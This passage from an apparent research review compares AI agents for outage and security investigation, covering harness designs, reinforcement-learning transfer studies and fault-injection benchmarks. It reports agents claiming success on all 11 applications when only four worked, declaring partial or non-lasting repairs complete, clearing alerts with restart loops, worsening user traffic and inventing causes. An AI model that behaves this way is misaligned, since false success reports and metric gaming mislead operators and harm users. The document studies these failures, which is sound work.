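When an alert arrives, several of the system's agents pursue different hypotheses at once. Each must set out the whole chain from cause to symptom, and the others look for gaps and try to disprove it. If no explanation survives, the system presents its evidence and suggests three or four ways to continue. VentureBeat reports the company's claim that this design more than doubled the accuracy of its root-cause analysis.

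Resolve AI measured the twofold gain internally, comparing the new system with earlier versions of its own product on hundreds of test cases it wrote to resemble its customers' failures. A twofold gain could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and the difference would matter to a customer. The comparison also does not show whether the product beats a generalist agent with the same access to the customer's systems.

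Microsoft had trouble with agents that specialised in particular Azure services. This doesn't refute Resolve AI's approach, because Resolve AI's agents investigate competing explanations instead. The two products are more alike than their makers' arguments suggest. Microsoft's generalist now starts separate agents to examine independent hypotheses, and it also reads a map of the customer's resources and notes from past work.

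There is independent evidence that agents do better when another agent checks their work. Li and colleagues asked an agent to get 11 applications running from their source code. Working alone, it reported success every time, but only four applications passed an outside test. When a separate agent judged whether each application was healthy, all 11 passed, though the average run took more than twice as long and used about three and a half times as many tokens. Checking agents are not specific to incidents, however. Slack already uses one for security, and a generalist could adopt this part of the specialist's design too.

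### Comparisons with the model held fixed

To find out what a harness contributes, researchers need to change it while keeping the model and tasks the same. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran a general agent based on Codex, with the same code, prompts and tools throughout, on ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, mazes and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. On the puzzles, Rodionov compared it with a specialised agent that used the same models.

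He first changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure instead of continuing until it finished. A simple script, not a person, responded to the reports by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on. He developed this change on the puzzles, where it raised the average score with every model and setting. The improvement carried over to the mazes, where it helped in seven of eight comparisons, by up to about 5 points. On Terminal-Bench, the closest of the three to operational work, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with no clear benefit overall.

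The specialised agent still scored higher on the puzzles. It had no extra facts about the games, but its harness organised its observations by level and attempt, made it write down how the game worked, and restarted a level automatically after a loss. The general agent could have done all of this itself. Rodionov then made a version of the general agent in which a script handled only the restarts. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for the weakest and strongest configurations he tested.

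| Agent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| With the instruction to stop and report | 34.9 | 91.0 |
| With automatic restarts as well | 45.9 | 93.3 |
| Specialised agent | 53.2 | 97.9 |

Automatic restarts closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the general agent, which stops to report, and the specialised agent, even though the general agent's instructions already explained when to restart. A comparable step in a security investigation might be checking other machines for signs of the same intruder, which an agent may do less reliably than a script even when its instructions call for it.

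The specialised harness's lead over the agent that stops to report fell from 18 points with the weaker model to 7 with the stronger one. This is weak evidence that specialised harnesses will soon stop mattering, because the stronger model had only 9 points left to gain and the specialised harness gained three-quarters of them. By Rodionov's measure, the specialised harness also used about 4.5 times as much computation with the weaker model and 1.5 times as much with the stronger. Some of its advantage may come from doing more work rather than from better organisation, and his experiments can't separate the two.

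Rodionov also summarises a broader comparison, *General agent evaluation* (Bandel and colleagues, 2026), which ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks without tailoring the designs to each benchmark. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall scores than the choice of agent design, although the design still mattered for any given model. This gives some support to the view that a good model keeps much of its ability across different tasks.

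Other comparisons give very different estimates of how much tailoring helps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a single generalist harness on three benchmarks to test whether tailored ones justified the effort. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of coding problems with SWE-agent, a harness designed for coding, and 34% with the generalist one. The large gap may partly reflect a weak generalist harness, since different teams build these harnesses on different budgets. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, finds that simple harnesses with well-chosen commands can perform nearly as well as elaborate ones on coding problems.

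Studies of engineering simulation, such as modelling airflow, point the opposite way. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) found that the best of four off-the-shelf coding agents matched or beat the specialist agent's published result on every benchmark tested. But taking the best of four favours the general agents, and the specialists may have used older models. Most of these benchmarks also counted a run as successful if the simulation finished, even if its answer was inaccurate.

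SREGym provides the most direct comparison for operational work. Clark and colleagues ran Stratus, an agent designed for incidents, and Claude Code on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each agent three attempts at every problem. Some runs also included brief, unrelated disturbances like those in busy systems.

| Measure | Stratus | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis and repair, no disturbances | 54.8% | 60.7% |
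| Correct diagnosis and repair, with disturbances | 39.6% | 53.7% |
| Successful repair, no disturbances | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| Successful repair, with disturbances | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| Average tokens per run, no disturbances | 812,000 | 1,470,000 |

With about 270 runs for each agent, the 6-point gap in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the 14-point gap with disturbances probably isn't. Several of the researchers also helped to build Stratus, so they had no obvious reason to favour the other agent. An agent made for writing software did at least as well overall as one made for incidents, which is some evidence that general agents can do operational work.

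It also makes transfer harder to measure. If Claude Code is the baseline and Stratus the specialist, the specialist scores below the baseline and has no advantage to transfer. A security agent that solved 57% of the undisturbed problems would do worse than Claude Code, yet the formula would give it a transfer share of about 0.6 because both differences are negative. A meaningful test would need a specialist that outperforms the baseline.

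Stratus did cost less to run. Its harness filters the telemetry before passing it to the model, and Claude Code used 1.8 times as many tokens on the undisturbed problems. Xanthos makes a similar claim for Resolve AI. He says a company that built its own system from a general model would spend more on tokens than it would pay for his product. The SREGym result makes that claim more plausible, although it concerns a different agent and doesn't include Resolve AI's prices.

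## What training on one task does for another

If incident response and security investigation depend on the same reasoning skills, training a model to find the causes of outages should also make it better at investigating intrusions. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer mostly with games, simulated shops and mathematics, and their results conflict.

### How an agent learns from its attempts

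Reinforcement learning needs an environment, meaning a system that responds to the agent's actions, such as a game or a test copy of a payment service. The agent attempts a task there and a program scores the outcome. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely, and repeats this with new tasks.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, use a common version of this method called GRPO. Their agent attempts each task eight times, scoring 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a small penalty for invalid commands. The software compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

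advantage of an attempt = (its score − the average of the eight scores) ÷ the standard deviation of the eight scores

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.3. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely, while other terms in the calculation discourage large changes to the model. If all eight attempts score 0, none is better than the average and the agent learns nothing, so a model has to succeed occasionally before this method can improve it.

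Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Suppose a company trains an agent on outages that it causes by releasing broken software. In some attempts, the agent undoes the latest release and checks that customers' requests are working again. In others, it undoes the release and stops. Both approaches succeed, so the agent becomes more likely to check its results, but also to blame the latest release without investigating. The habit of checking could help in security investigations or in reducing infrastructure costs. Blaming the latest release works only because of how the company caused the training outages, and it would fail when the cause is a stolen password. Adding outages with other causes would help the training separate the two habits, because an agent that only undoes the release would fail on them.

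### Better at one game, worse at the others

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, separately in each of four text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a customer's request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, such as fetching things from a fridge, and in SciWorld, it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps in one environment, then tested it in the others, and repeated each experiment three times.

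The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two better starting points. They briefly trained one copy with reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained another to imitate worked examples, including expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They compare this second method to mid-training, an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning.

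The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the copy trained to imitate worked examples. Brackets mark the environment where each version then underwent reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
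| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Each version improved a great deal in its own environment and got worse in all three of the others. The copy without worked examples did only slightly better: four of its six scores in unseen environments fell, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. Because the study trained a specialist in every environment, the transfer share can also be calculated from its figures. It is negative for all 12 scores in unseen environments in the table, ranging from about −0.03 to −0.40.

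The damage varied with the training environment. Liu and colleagues ranked the versions in each unseen environment and added up the ranks. Training on SciWorld did the least harm, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They link this order to two properties. State information richness is the amount of text describing the agent's situation at each step, which averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,900 and 3,100 in the others. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, which they estimated from the average number of steps in the starting model's attempts, counting each failure as 50 steps. The average was 34 steps in WebShop and between 42 and 44 in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban, the two least harmful environments, combine fairly rich descriptions with long sequences.

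Four environments are very few for finding a pattern, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. Their estimate of planning complexity may also mostly measure difficulty. It counts each failure as 50 steps, which raises the average where the model fails often, and ranking the four environments by average steps gives the same order as ranking them by the starting model's failure rate.

Another possible explanation is that training on ALFWorld did the most harm because the model learned the most there. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban version for twice as long, until it had improved more in Sokoban than the ALFWorld version had in ALFWorld. The Sokoban version still scored higher in WebShop, at 36.9% compared with 30.5%, but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld version's 10.0%. The choice of environment therefore seems to matter, but the amount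 of training may matter too.

Similarity between tasks was a poor predictor of whether training on one would help with another. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet the version trained on box-pushing puzzles did better in SciWorld than the one trained on ALFWorld's household tasks. Outage and intrusion investigations also look alike, since both involve searching logs for a cause, but these results suggest caution about expecting training to transfer between them because of that similarity.

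### Limiting the damage

Liu and colleagues then tested information richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations. A household task might mention the colour of a wall, or a monitor showing a page from an online shop. The goals, actions and scoring stayed the same, and the additions appeared in about half of the training attempts.

With the added text, scores in unseen environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The biggest improvement was in WebShop after Sokoban training, where the model scored 24.8% with the added text and 15.0% without it. This is the study's best evidence about causes, because the researchers changed only the text. But in 14 of the 15 cases the model still scored lower than it had before training, so the added text mostly reduced the loss. Liu and colleagues think the text teaches the agent to pick out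 relevant information and rely less on patterns peculiar to one environment. Telemetry from real systems already contains much irrelevant material, so an agent trained on it might get some of this benefit without added text.

Mid-training on worked examples protected the model's performance in the environments they covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the WebShop score of the copy without mid-training fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the mid-trained copy's fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. The examples didn't include Sokoban, and they seem to have made the model more likely to lose skill there. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the mid-trained copy's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other copy's stayed at about 12.5%. By analogy, a company that prepared a model with examples of outages and intrusions, then trained it on outages, might preserve its security skills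 but weaken its ability to reduce infrastructure costs.

Letting the model write out its reasoning before each action usually helped with transfer, with a few exceptions, mostly in tests on Sokoban. It did not always help with the task in training. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model gained 61 points in Sokoban instead of 36, but did worse in all three other environments. After training in ALFWorld, the model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1% without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that acts without written reasoning can learn shortcuts that work in only one environment. But they switched off reasoning during both training and testing and give no scores for the starting models without it, so some of the drop may come from the test conditions.

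### Keeping the tool and changing the subject

A study that kept the tool the same found much better transfer. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python programs. They rewarded correct answers and properly written tool calls. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions, problems that require applying theorems, and questions on a broad range of subjects, including biology, business and philosophy.

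The trained model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.2 on these three sets, compared with 44.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. With 32 billion parameters, the averages were 62.0 and 51.8. Some of the test questions were mathematical, but the trained models also did better on the others. The smallest gain was 3 points, for the smaller model on graduate science, and the largest was 14 points, for the larger model on the broad collection.

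Without the training, giving the ordinary models the Python tool lowered their averages to 38.7 and 46.6. During training, the share of properly formatted tool calls rose from 30% to 100%, and the average number of exchanges with the tool per problem rose from 1.6 to 4. The models had apparently learned to run a program, read the result and continue, a habit that could carry over to other work.

Much of the gain depended on consistent formatting. Chen and colleagues removed three components one at a time: the standard way of giving answers, the two-part reward and the template that separates reasoning from tool calls. Each removal cut the smaller model's score on the broad collection from 73.6 to between 60 and 65, close to the ordinary model's 60.4 without the tool. The comparison also isn't strictly before and after training, because the ordinary models had already learned to follow instructions,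 while the trained ones started from versions that hadn't.

Chen and colleagues changed the subject of the questions but kept the same tool and kind of goal. Liu and colleagues changed the descriptions, the available actions and the goals at once, which may explain why they found losses. Operational tasks fall between these two cases because the command-line tools can stay the same while the goal changes. Skill with the tools seems more likely to transfer than judgement about the answer, though current models may already use the tools well enough that training adds little.

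### Variety in training

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried training on a wide range of invented tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that built 1,827 small environments, each with a database, a set of tools and programs that check solutions. The tasks include problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and keeps meal spending within a limit that depends on the price of the hotel.

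Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's results on three tests of tool use, including one of customer-service conversations. A related model whose reinforcement learning covered only coding and search did not improve on the same tests. DeepSeek presents these results in a chart without stating the scores. The models also came from different training runs, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

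The result is still what we would expect if variety discourages tricks that only work in one environment. In the earlier example, blaming the latest release worked only because every outage had the same kind of cause. With 1,827 environments, a trick that works in one will usually fail in the rest. DeepSeek also needed relatively few general tasks. The full model trained on 4,417 of them, alongside about 25,000 coding tasks and 50,000 search tasks.

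By contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi used about 120,000 coding tasks, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for its full model, and the larger scale may have helped. But the training mix also included search and general tasks, so coding may not account for all the gains.

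### Security skill from general training

A model can also become good at security through general improvement, rather than by carrying over a skill from another narrow job. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise attributes them to the model's coding and reasoning skills.

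This is some evidence that general training can produce specialised skills, but it is the company's own account and includes no experiment that isolates the cause. The word "explicitly" also leaves open how much security material the training data contained. Finding a flaw by reading code is closer to programming than to working out from logs whether somebody has used it. Even if the same skills help with investigations, they belong to the baseline and don't count as transfer from incident response.

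Some developers train models specifically for security instead. *OpenSOC-AI* (2026) took a general model with only 1.1 billion parameters and tuned it to classify threats in security logs. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 68% after less than five minutes of training. The 0% is misleading, because the original model answered in ordinary prose and the scoring program accepted only a fixed format. Accuracy at judging severity also rose, from 28% to 58%, but if the original model produced no usable fields, as the paper reports, it's unclear what the 28% measures. It would have been fairer to show the original model a few correctly formatted examples or have a person mark its answers.

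*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) measures what reinforcement learning added to a model already specialised in security. The model's scores rose by 5.8 points on matching vulnerabilities to the type of weakness behind them and by 9.7 points on identifying attackers' techniques. They rose by 36 and 45 points on two sets of general questions that require combining several facts. The training mixed security with mathematics and instruction-following, so these results can't show how much the security examples contributed. They also don't include a comparison with a general model trained equally well in everything except security.

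*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) offers a closer comparison on operational work. It describes an agent that plans recovery from security incidents, with recovery times 23% shorter than those of frontier models. But the agent also used a planning method inspired by tree search, which explores several sequences of actions before choosing one, so a general model with the same planner might have done as well. None of these studies isolates the benefit of specialising a model in security, because none compares a specialist with an equally capable general model using the same harness on the same investigations.

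### From games to outages

A search found no study that trained an agent on outages, as Resolve AI did, and then tested it on security investigations, or did the reverse. Most of the evidence about training so far comes from tasks that differ from operational work in several important ways.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, finds that transfer between subjects depends heavily on the domain and on how much of it was covered in pretraining, the model's initial training on a huge body of text. Performance on abstract logic, which pretraining covers less well, improved very little after training on other subjects. Results from mathematics, which public text covers thoroughly, may therefore overstate how well an agent's skills would transfer to the parts of a company's systems that aren't public.

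Operational work is also harder to score than puzzles or arithmetic, where a program can check whether a box has reached its target or a sum is correct. In incident response, a simple score might reward the agent whenever an alert clears, which could teach it to suppress symptoms. If every training task contains a real fault, the agent may also learn to always expect one. That would mislead it in security investigations, many of which should end with an innocent explanation, and in cost work, where the servers may already be the right size.

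In a game, an agent can safely get a box stuck in seven attempts and learn from the eighth, but a single mistake in production could delete a customer's database. Companies can train agents on copies of their systems instead, though an agent that has learned to experiment freely there may need to be restrained in production. The games are also much smaller than operational systems. A typical description in Liu and colleagues' environments is about 3,000 characters long, far shorter than the handful of Microsoft log entries that overflowed an agent's context.

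The losses in the games are less worrying for two reasons. Liu and colleagues used a small model, and a larger one might retain more of its other skills. Their four environments also had little in common, while outages, intrusions and cost problems at one company involve many of the same machines and commands. Researchers could test this directly by training a separate copy of a current model on each of the three operational tasks, using the same tools, and comparing each copy with the original model on the other two tasks.

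## Incident response: results on unfamiliar systems and faults

Sellers usually claim that agents' skill at incident response carries over to other work, which assumes that agents have that skill. The best agents can now repair more than half of the faults that researchers set them. They do much worse at explaining unfamiliar kinds of failure, and they reach some of their correct answers with little evidence.

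### How a fault-injection benchmark works

Companies rarely publish full records of their outages, so researchers create their own failures. In one SREGym problem, Clark and colleagues run a small social network on a test cluster, with software that imitates its users. They give one of its services the wrong network port, so requests to that service fail. The agent can query metrics, logs and request traces and run commands, but nobody tells it about the port. It submits a diagnosis, then repairs the system and reports that it has finished.

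Because the researchers caused the fault, they already know the correct diagnosis, called the ground truth. A language model compares the agent's diagnosis with it by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began rather than one affected by it. Seven out of nine is a pass. In a check of 100 diagnoses, the model's grading matched a human expert's on 95. A separate program checks whether the repair removed the fault and the system is healthy again.

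In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test agents on recordings of broken systems instead of live ones. They broke two test applications in 57 ways and stored what 12 diagnostic tools returned each time, producing 754 cases. Agents choose their own queries and all draw on the same evidence, but they can't try a repair. They also get a list of possible components and fault types, so a lucky guess is more likely than in a real outage.

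*Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, set in business software, an online shop and a workplace chat service. Its builders aimed the tasks at weaknesses they had found in the best models, so low scores are partly by design.

In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to work out for itself whether anything is wrong, whereas in most benchmarks it is told that there is an incident. The agent wakes every two minutes and reads the alerts. About sixty faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at a time.

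### Finding a fault, explaining it and repairing it

The table gives the best score on each measure.

| Benchmark | What the agent had to do | Best score | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Marathon | Link a fault to its alerts | 77.5% | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 |
| SRE-Marathon | Name the faulty service and what was wrong in it | 49.1% | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 |
| SRE-Marathon | Repair the fault in time | 2.4% | Fixed rules, no language model |
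| Cloud-OpsBench, 11 services | Name the component and type of fault | 86% | Codex with GLM-5.1 |
| Cloud-OpsBench, 41 services | Name the component and type of fault | 68% | GPT-5 |
| SREGym | Name the cause | 72.6% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SREGym | Repair the system | 78.5% | Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Incident-Arena | Make a safe repair that lasts | 59% | GPT-6 Astra |

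These scores come from different models and tasks, so the gaps between benchmarks mean little. SRE-Marathon is the only one of the four that tests detection. Among agents running Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, those that linked many faults to alerts took a median of about two and a half to three minutes to report them. Linking is an easy test, though, because an agent gets credit if its report contains one alert that the fault could have caused, and between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, fit more than one active fault. One agent linked 77% of the faults to alerts but located none of them.

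The repair rate is very low partly because agents had little time to fix each fault. Tian and colleagues remove each fault after four to twelve minutes, and the fastest method's successful repairs took a median of almost seven minutes. They also tested only two models and spent less than $8 on each run, so a stronger model might do better. In shorter runs with five faults, a simple agent handled 16.7% of the faults from alert through repair, compared with none in the full-length runs, although other conditions also differed.

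Some agents did harm. With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine agents left users with at least 24% more failed or slow requests than a matching run with no intervention.

An agent can also repair a system it hasn't understood. In SREGym, agents repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Clark and colleagues give two reasons. Agents often matched a familiar symptom to its usual remedy without finding the cause. In other cases they noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again, which is how the claimed pattern of reasoning should work.

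A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sensible repair. *Incident-Arena* cites R2Act, a study in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. It also cites DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93% of the test scenarios, compared with 18% for the best automated system. A survey by Bilal and colleagues finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change systems.

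### Repairs that last

A restart can make a symptom disappear without removing its cause, so the symptom's disappearance is not enough to show that a repair worked. If a program slowly uses up its server's memory, restarting it makes the service fast again only until the memory next runs out. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop of restarts "solves" 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, because it clears the alert. A restart can also undo a repair if the agent changed a setting in the running program but not in the file that the program reads when it starts.

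*Incident-Arena* therefore uses a stricter test. After the agent finishes, simulated users keep working for three minutes while the grading software measures errors and delays. The software then restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger. It also checks that the data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task permits. Agents can't see these checks, so some may fail for breaking limits they couldn't have known about.

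Ten models made 3,000 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%, averaged over their reasoning-effort settings. For the best single setting, the paper gives figures between 60% and 65% in different places. With only 20 tasks, the 95% range for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but failed after a restart or when the fault was triggered again. In another test, the researchers made a fault return about once a second, so that no repair could hold. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 attempts. Each time, it had validated its repair, as the pattern requires, but with only one database write, which happened to go through before the fault came back.

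Agents also had trouble knowing when to stop. In 1,638 attempts, they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of these attempts passed. About half of the failures came from finishing before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of work was still clearing. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, sometimes because the agent had kept changing settings after fixing the fault. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault, and agents often stopped after a partial repair. They made only some of the necessary changes in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

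A company will also want to know how consistently an agent solves the same problem. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row with probability *p*³. *Incident-Arena* averages this probability over the 20 tasks. GPT-6 Astra averages 41% for three successes in a row and 33% for five. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that solved 28% of tasks on a single attempt, averages 9% and 5%.

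GPT-6 Astra solved three tasks in every attempt and four in none. Because its successes are concentrated in this way, it succeeds three times in a row more often than the 21% expected if it had a 59% chance at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one of the four tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, in which a chat service's messages and then its storage slowed down, in 87% of its attempts. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle a particular fault, even within incident response.

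### New faults in new places

SREGym tests new systems separately from new kinds of fault. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from two earlier benchmarks, 43 put similar faults into different applications and components, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the earlier benchmarks lack. The table gives the percentage of attempts without added disturbances in which an agent both identified the cause and repaired it. Stratus and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.4.

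| Agent | Earlier problems | Similar faults, different systems | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 63.7 | 58.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Code | 60.8 | 70.5 | 28.2 |
| Codex | 57.8 | 61.2 | 15.4 |

The agents' scores changed little when familiar faults appeared in different systems. This is good evidence that the agents generalise in one modest way, and it makes it less likely that the models had memorised the earlier, public problems. On new kinds of failure, all three agents' scores fell by more than half.

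The fall is hard to measure precisely, because the 13 new problems gave only 39 attempts for each agent. Claude Code did better on them with disturbances (48.7%) than without (28.2%), which is probably chance. The new problems may also be harder for anyone, and Clark and colleagues report no scores for human engineers, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to unfamiliarity and how much to difficulty.

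For Claude Code, the drop came entirely from diagnosis. It named the cause in 74.5% of attempts at the earlier problems and 38.5% of attempts at the new kinds, while its repair rate rose from 71.6% to 74.4%. A company may be satisfied with a repair that restores its service without a diagnosis, but an agent that repairs systems by trying likely remedies is less useful for a security investigation, where the customer wants to know the cause.

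In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code made three attempts each, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none checked the disk's diagnostic records. Another new problem was a metastable failure, in which a brief shock leaves a system unable to recover even after the shock has passed. The researchers set an application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. When the processors were briefly busy, requests timed out together and the retries kept the system overloaded. Across the metastable problems, no agent identified both of the causes that combined to produce the failure.

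Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on a small shop application with 11 services and a ticketing system with 41. Average accuracy was 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticketing system. When run in a simple loop, GPT-5 scored 68% on each system, but GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 78% on the shop to 53% on the ticketing system. In the ticketing system, several services shared a database, and agents often blamed a service that reported database errors when the database itself was at fault. The mix of faults also differed between the systems, so size may not account for the whole gap. The ticketing system's hardest cases were overloads and slow or unreliable networks that left no explicit message. GPT-5 got none of these right, and the best model got 29%.

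Agents managed fairly well without a written procedure. Wang and colleagues turned GPT-5's successful investigations into step-by-step guidance and gave it to three other models. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 71% on the shop and from 58% to 60% on the ticketing system, though one model did worse on the shop. Giving the models three similar past investigations instead of the guidance raised accuracy to 79% on the shop but lowered it to 56% on the ticketing system. These investigations covered the same root causes as the test cases, so the experiment did not test how much past experience would help with new root causes.

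SRE-Marathon gives stronger evidence for procedures. A set of fixed rules with no language model scored 33.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of linking, locating and repairing faults, higher than 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. The exception, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3, and it also uses rules to group the alerts before a model diagnoses them. Tian and colleagues wrote the fixed rules for their own benchmark, which may have raised the score. Rules are also fast, which matters when faults vanish within minutes.

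OpenRCA, a benchmark with 335 recorded cases, allows a closer test of what carries over between systems. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains that two of the benchmark's deployments share a vocabulary for faults. Researchers can therefore derive diagnostic rules from one and try them on the other. If the rules still worked, they would reflect something about faults in general and not just the characteristics of one system. The same test would be useful for the playbooks and memories that agents build up.

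### Whether agents follow the pattern

An agent can reach a correct diagnosis without validating its hypothesis. To check for this, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that would establish the cause in each case, allowing for different ways of finding them. In one case, a shop's shipping service was set to select machines labelled "shipping_service", but the machines were labelled "shippingservice". An agent saw that the service had selected no machines and noted the label in its settings. It correctly reported a mismatch without checking the machines' labels.

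GPT-5 reached a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the shop, nearly half of its correct answers there, and in 29.4% of cases on the ticketing system. It rarely collected all the evidence and still named the wrong cause, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in 21.7% of cases on the shop.

The researchers then read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to the setting or component responsible. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent guessed. In the other five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way the researchers had not listed. If these proportions held for GPT-5 alone, it would have guessed correctly in about 7% of its shop cases and stopped early in 24%.

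Stopping early isn't necessarily bad reasoning, and the inference about the shipping labels was good. But an agent that stops early relies on knowing what a message usually means, which may not help it in a job with different messages. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that OpenRCA 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, also found many correct identifications without proper grounds.

Agents also often fix on an early hypothesis. Clark and colleagues found that all their agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure, even when it was a passing disturbance. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the hypothesis. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) describes an agent that blamed an advertising service, which was always producing errors, when the fault was in the database. The same study found that some agents invented causes and others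 gave up on a source of evidence after one failed or empty query.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) reports that early fixation, arbitrary choice of evidence and stalled reasoning strongly predict a wrong diagnosis. Difficult cases could cause both these habits and the wrong diagnoses, so this doesn't prove that correcting the habits would help. *Beyond Fault Localization* offers a little evidence that it might, because an agent with two safeguards added to its harness got past the noisy advertising service and found the faulty part of the database.

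The harness can also make investigations more thorough. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop and in Codex, with the same diagnostic tools and the same limit on tool calls. On the ticketing system, Codex raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%, while using about 1.6 times as many tokens. Much of the discipline credited to the agent's reasoning in the shared-pattern argument may therefore come from the harness, which in this case was made for writing software.

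Of the 13 benchmarks that *Incident-Arena* compares, only ORCA-bench fully tests whether an agent can recognise that nothing is wrong. Its 1,079 tasks include 195 in which the system is healthy. The weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

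## Security investigation: results and what an opponent changes

The best models can now sort ordinary security alerts well and answer most set questions about a known attack. They do much worse when nobody tells them where to look, and an opponent can remove the evidence they need to correct their mistakes.

### From an alert to a list of what the intruder reached

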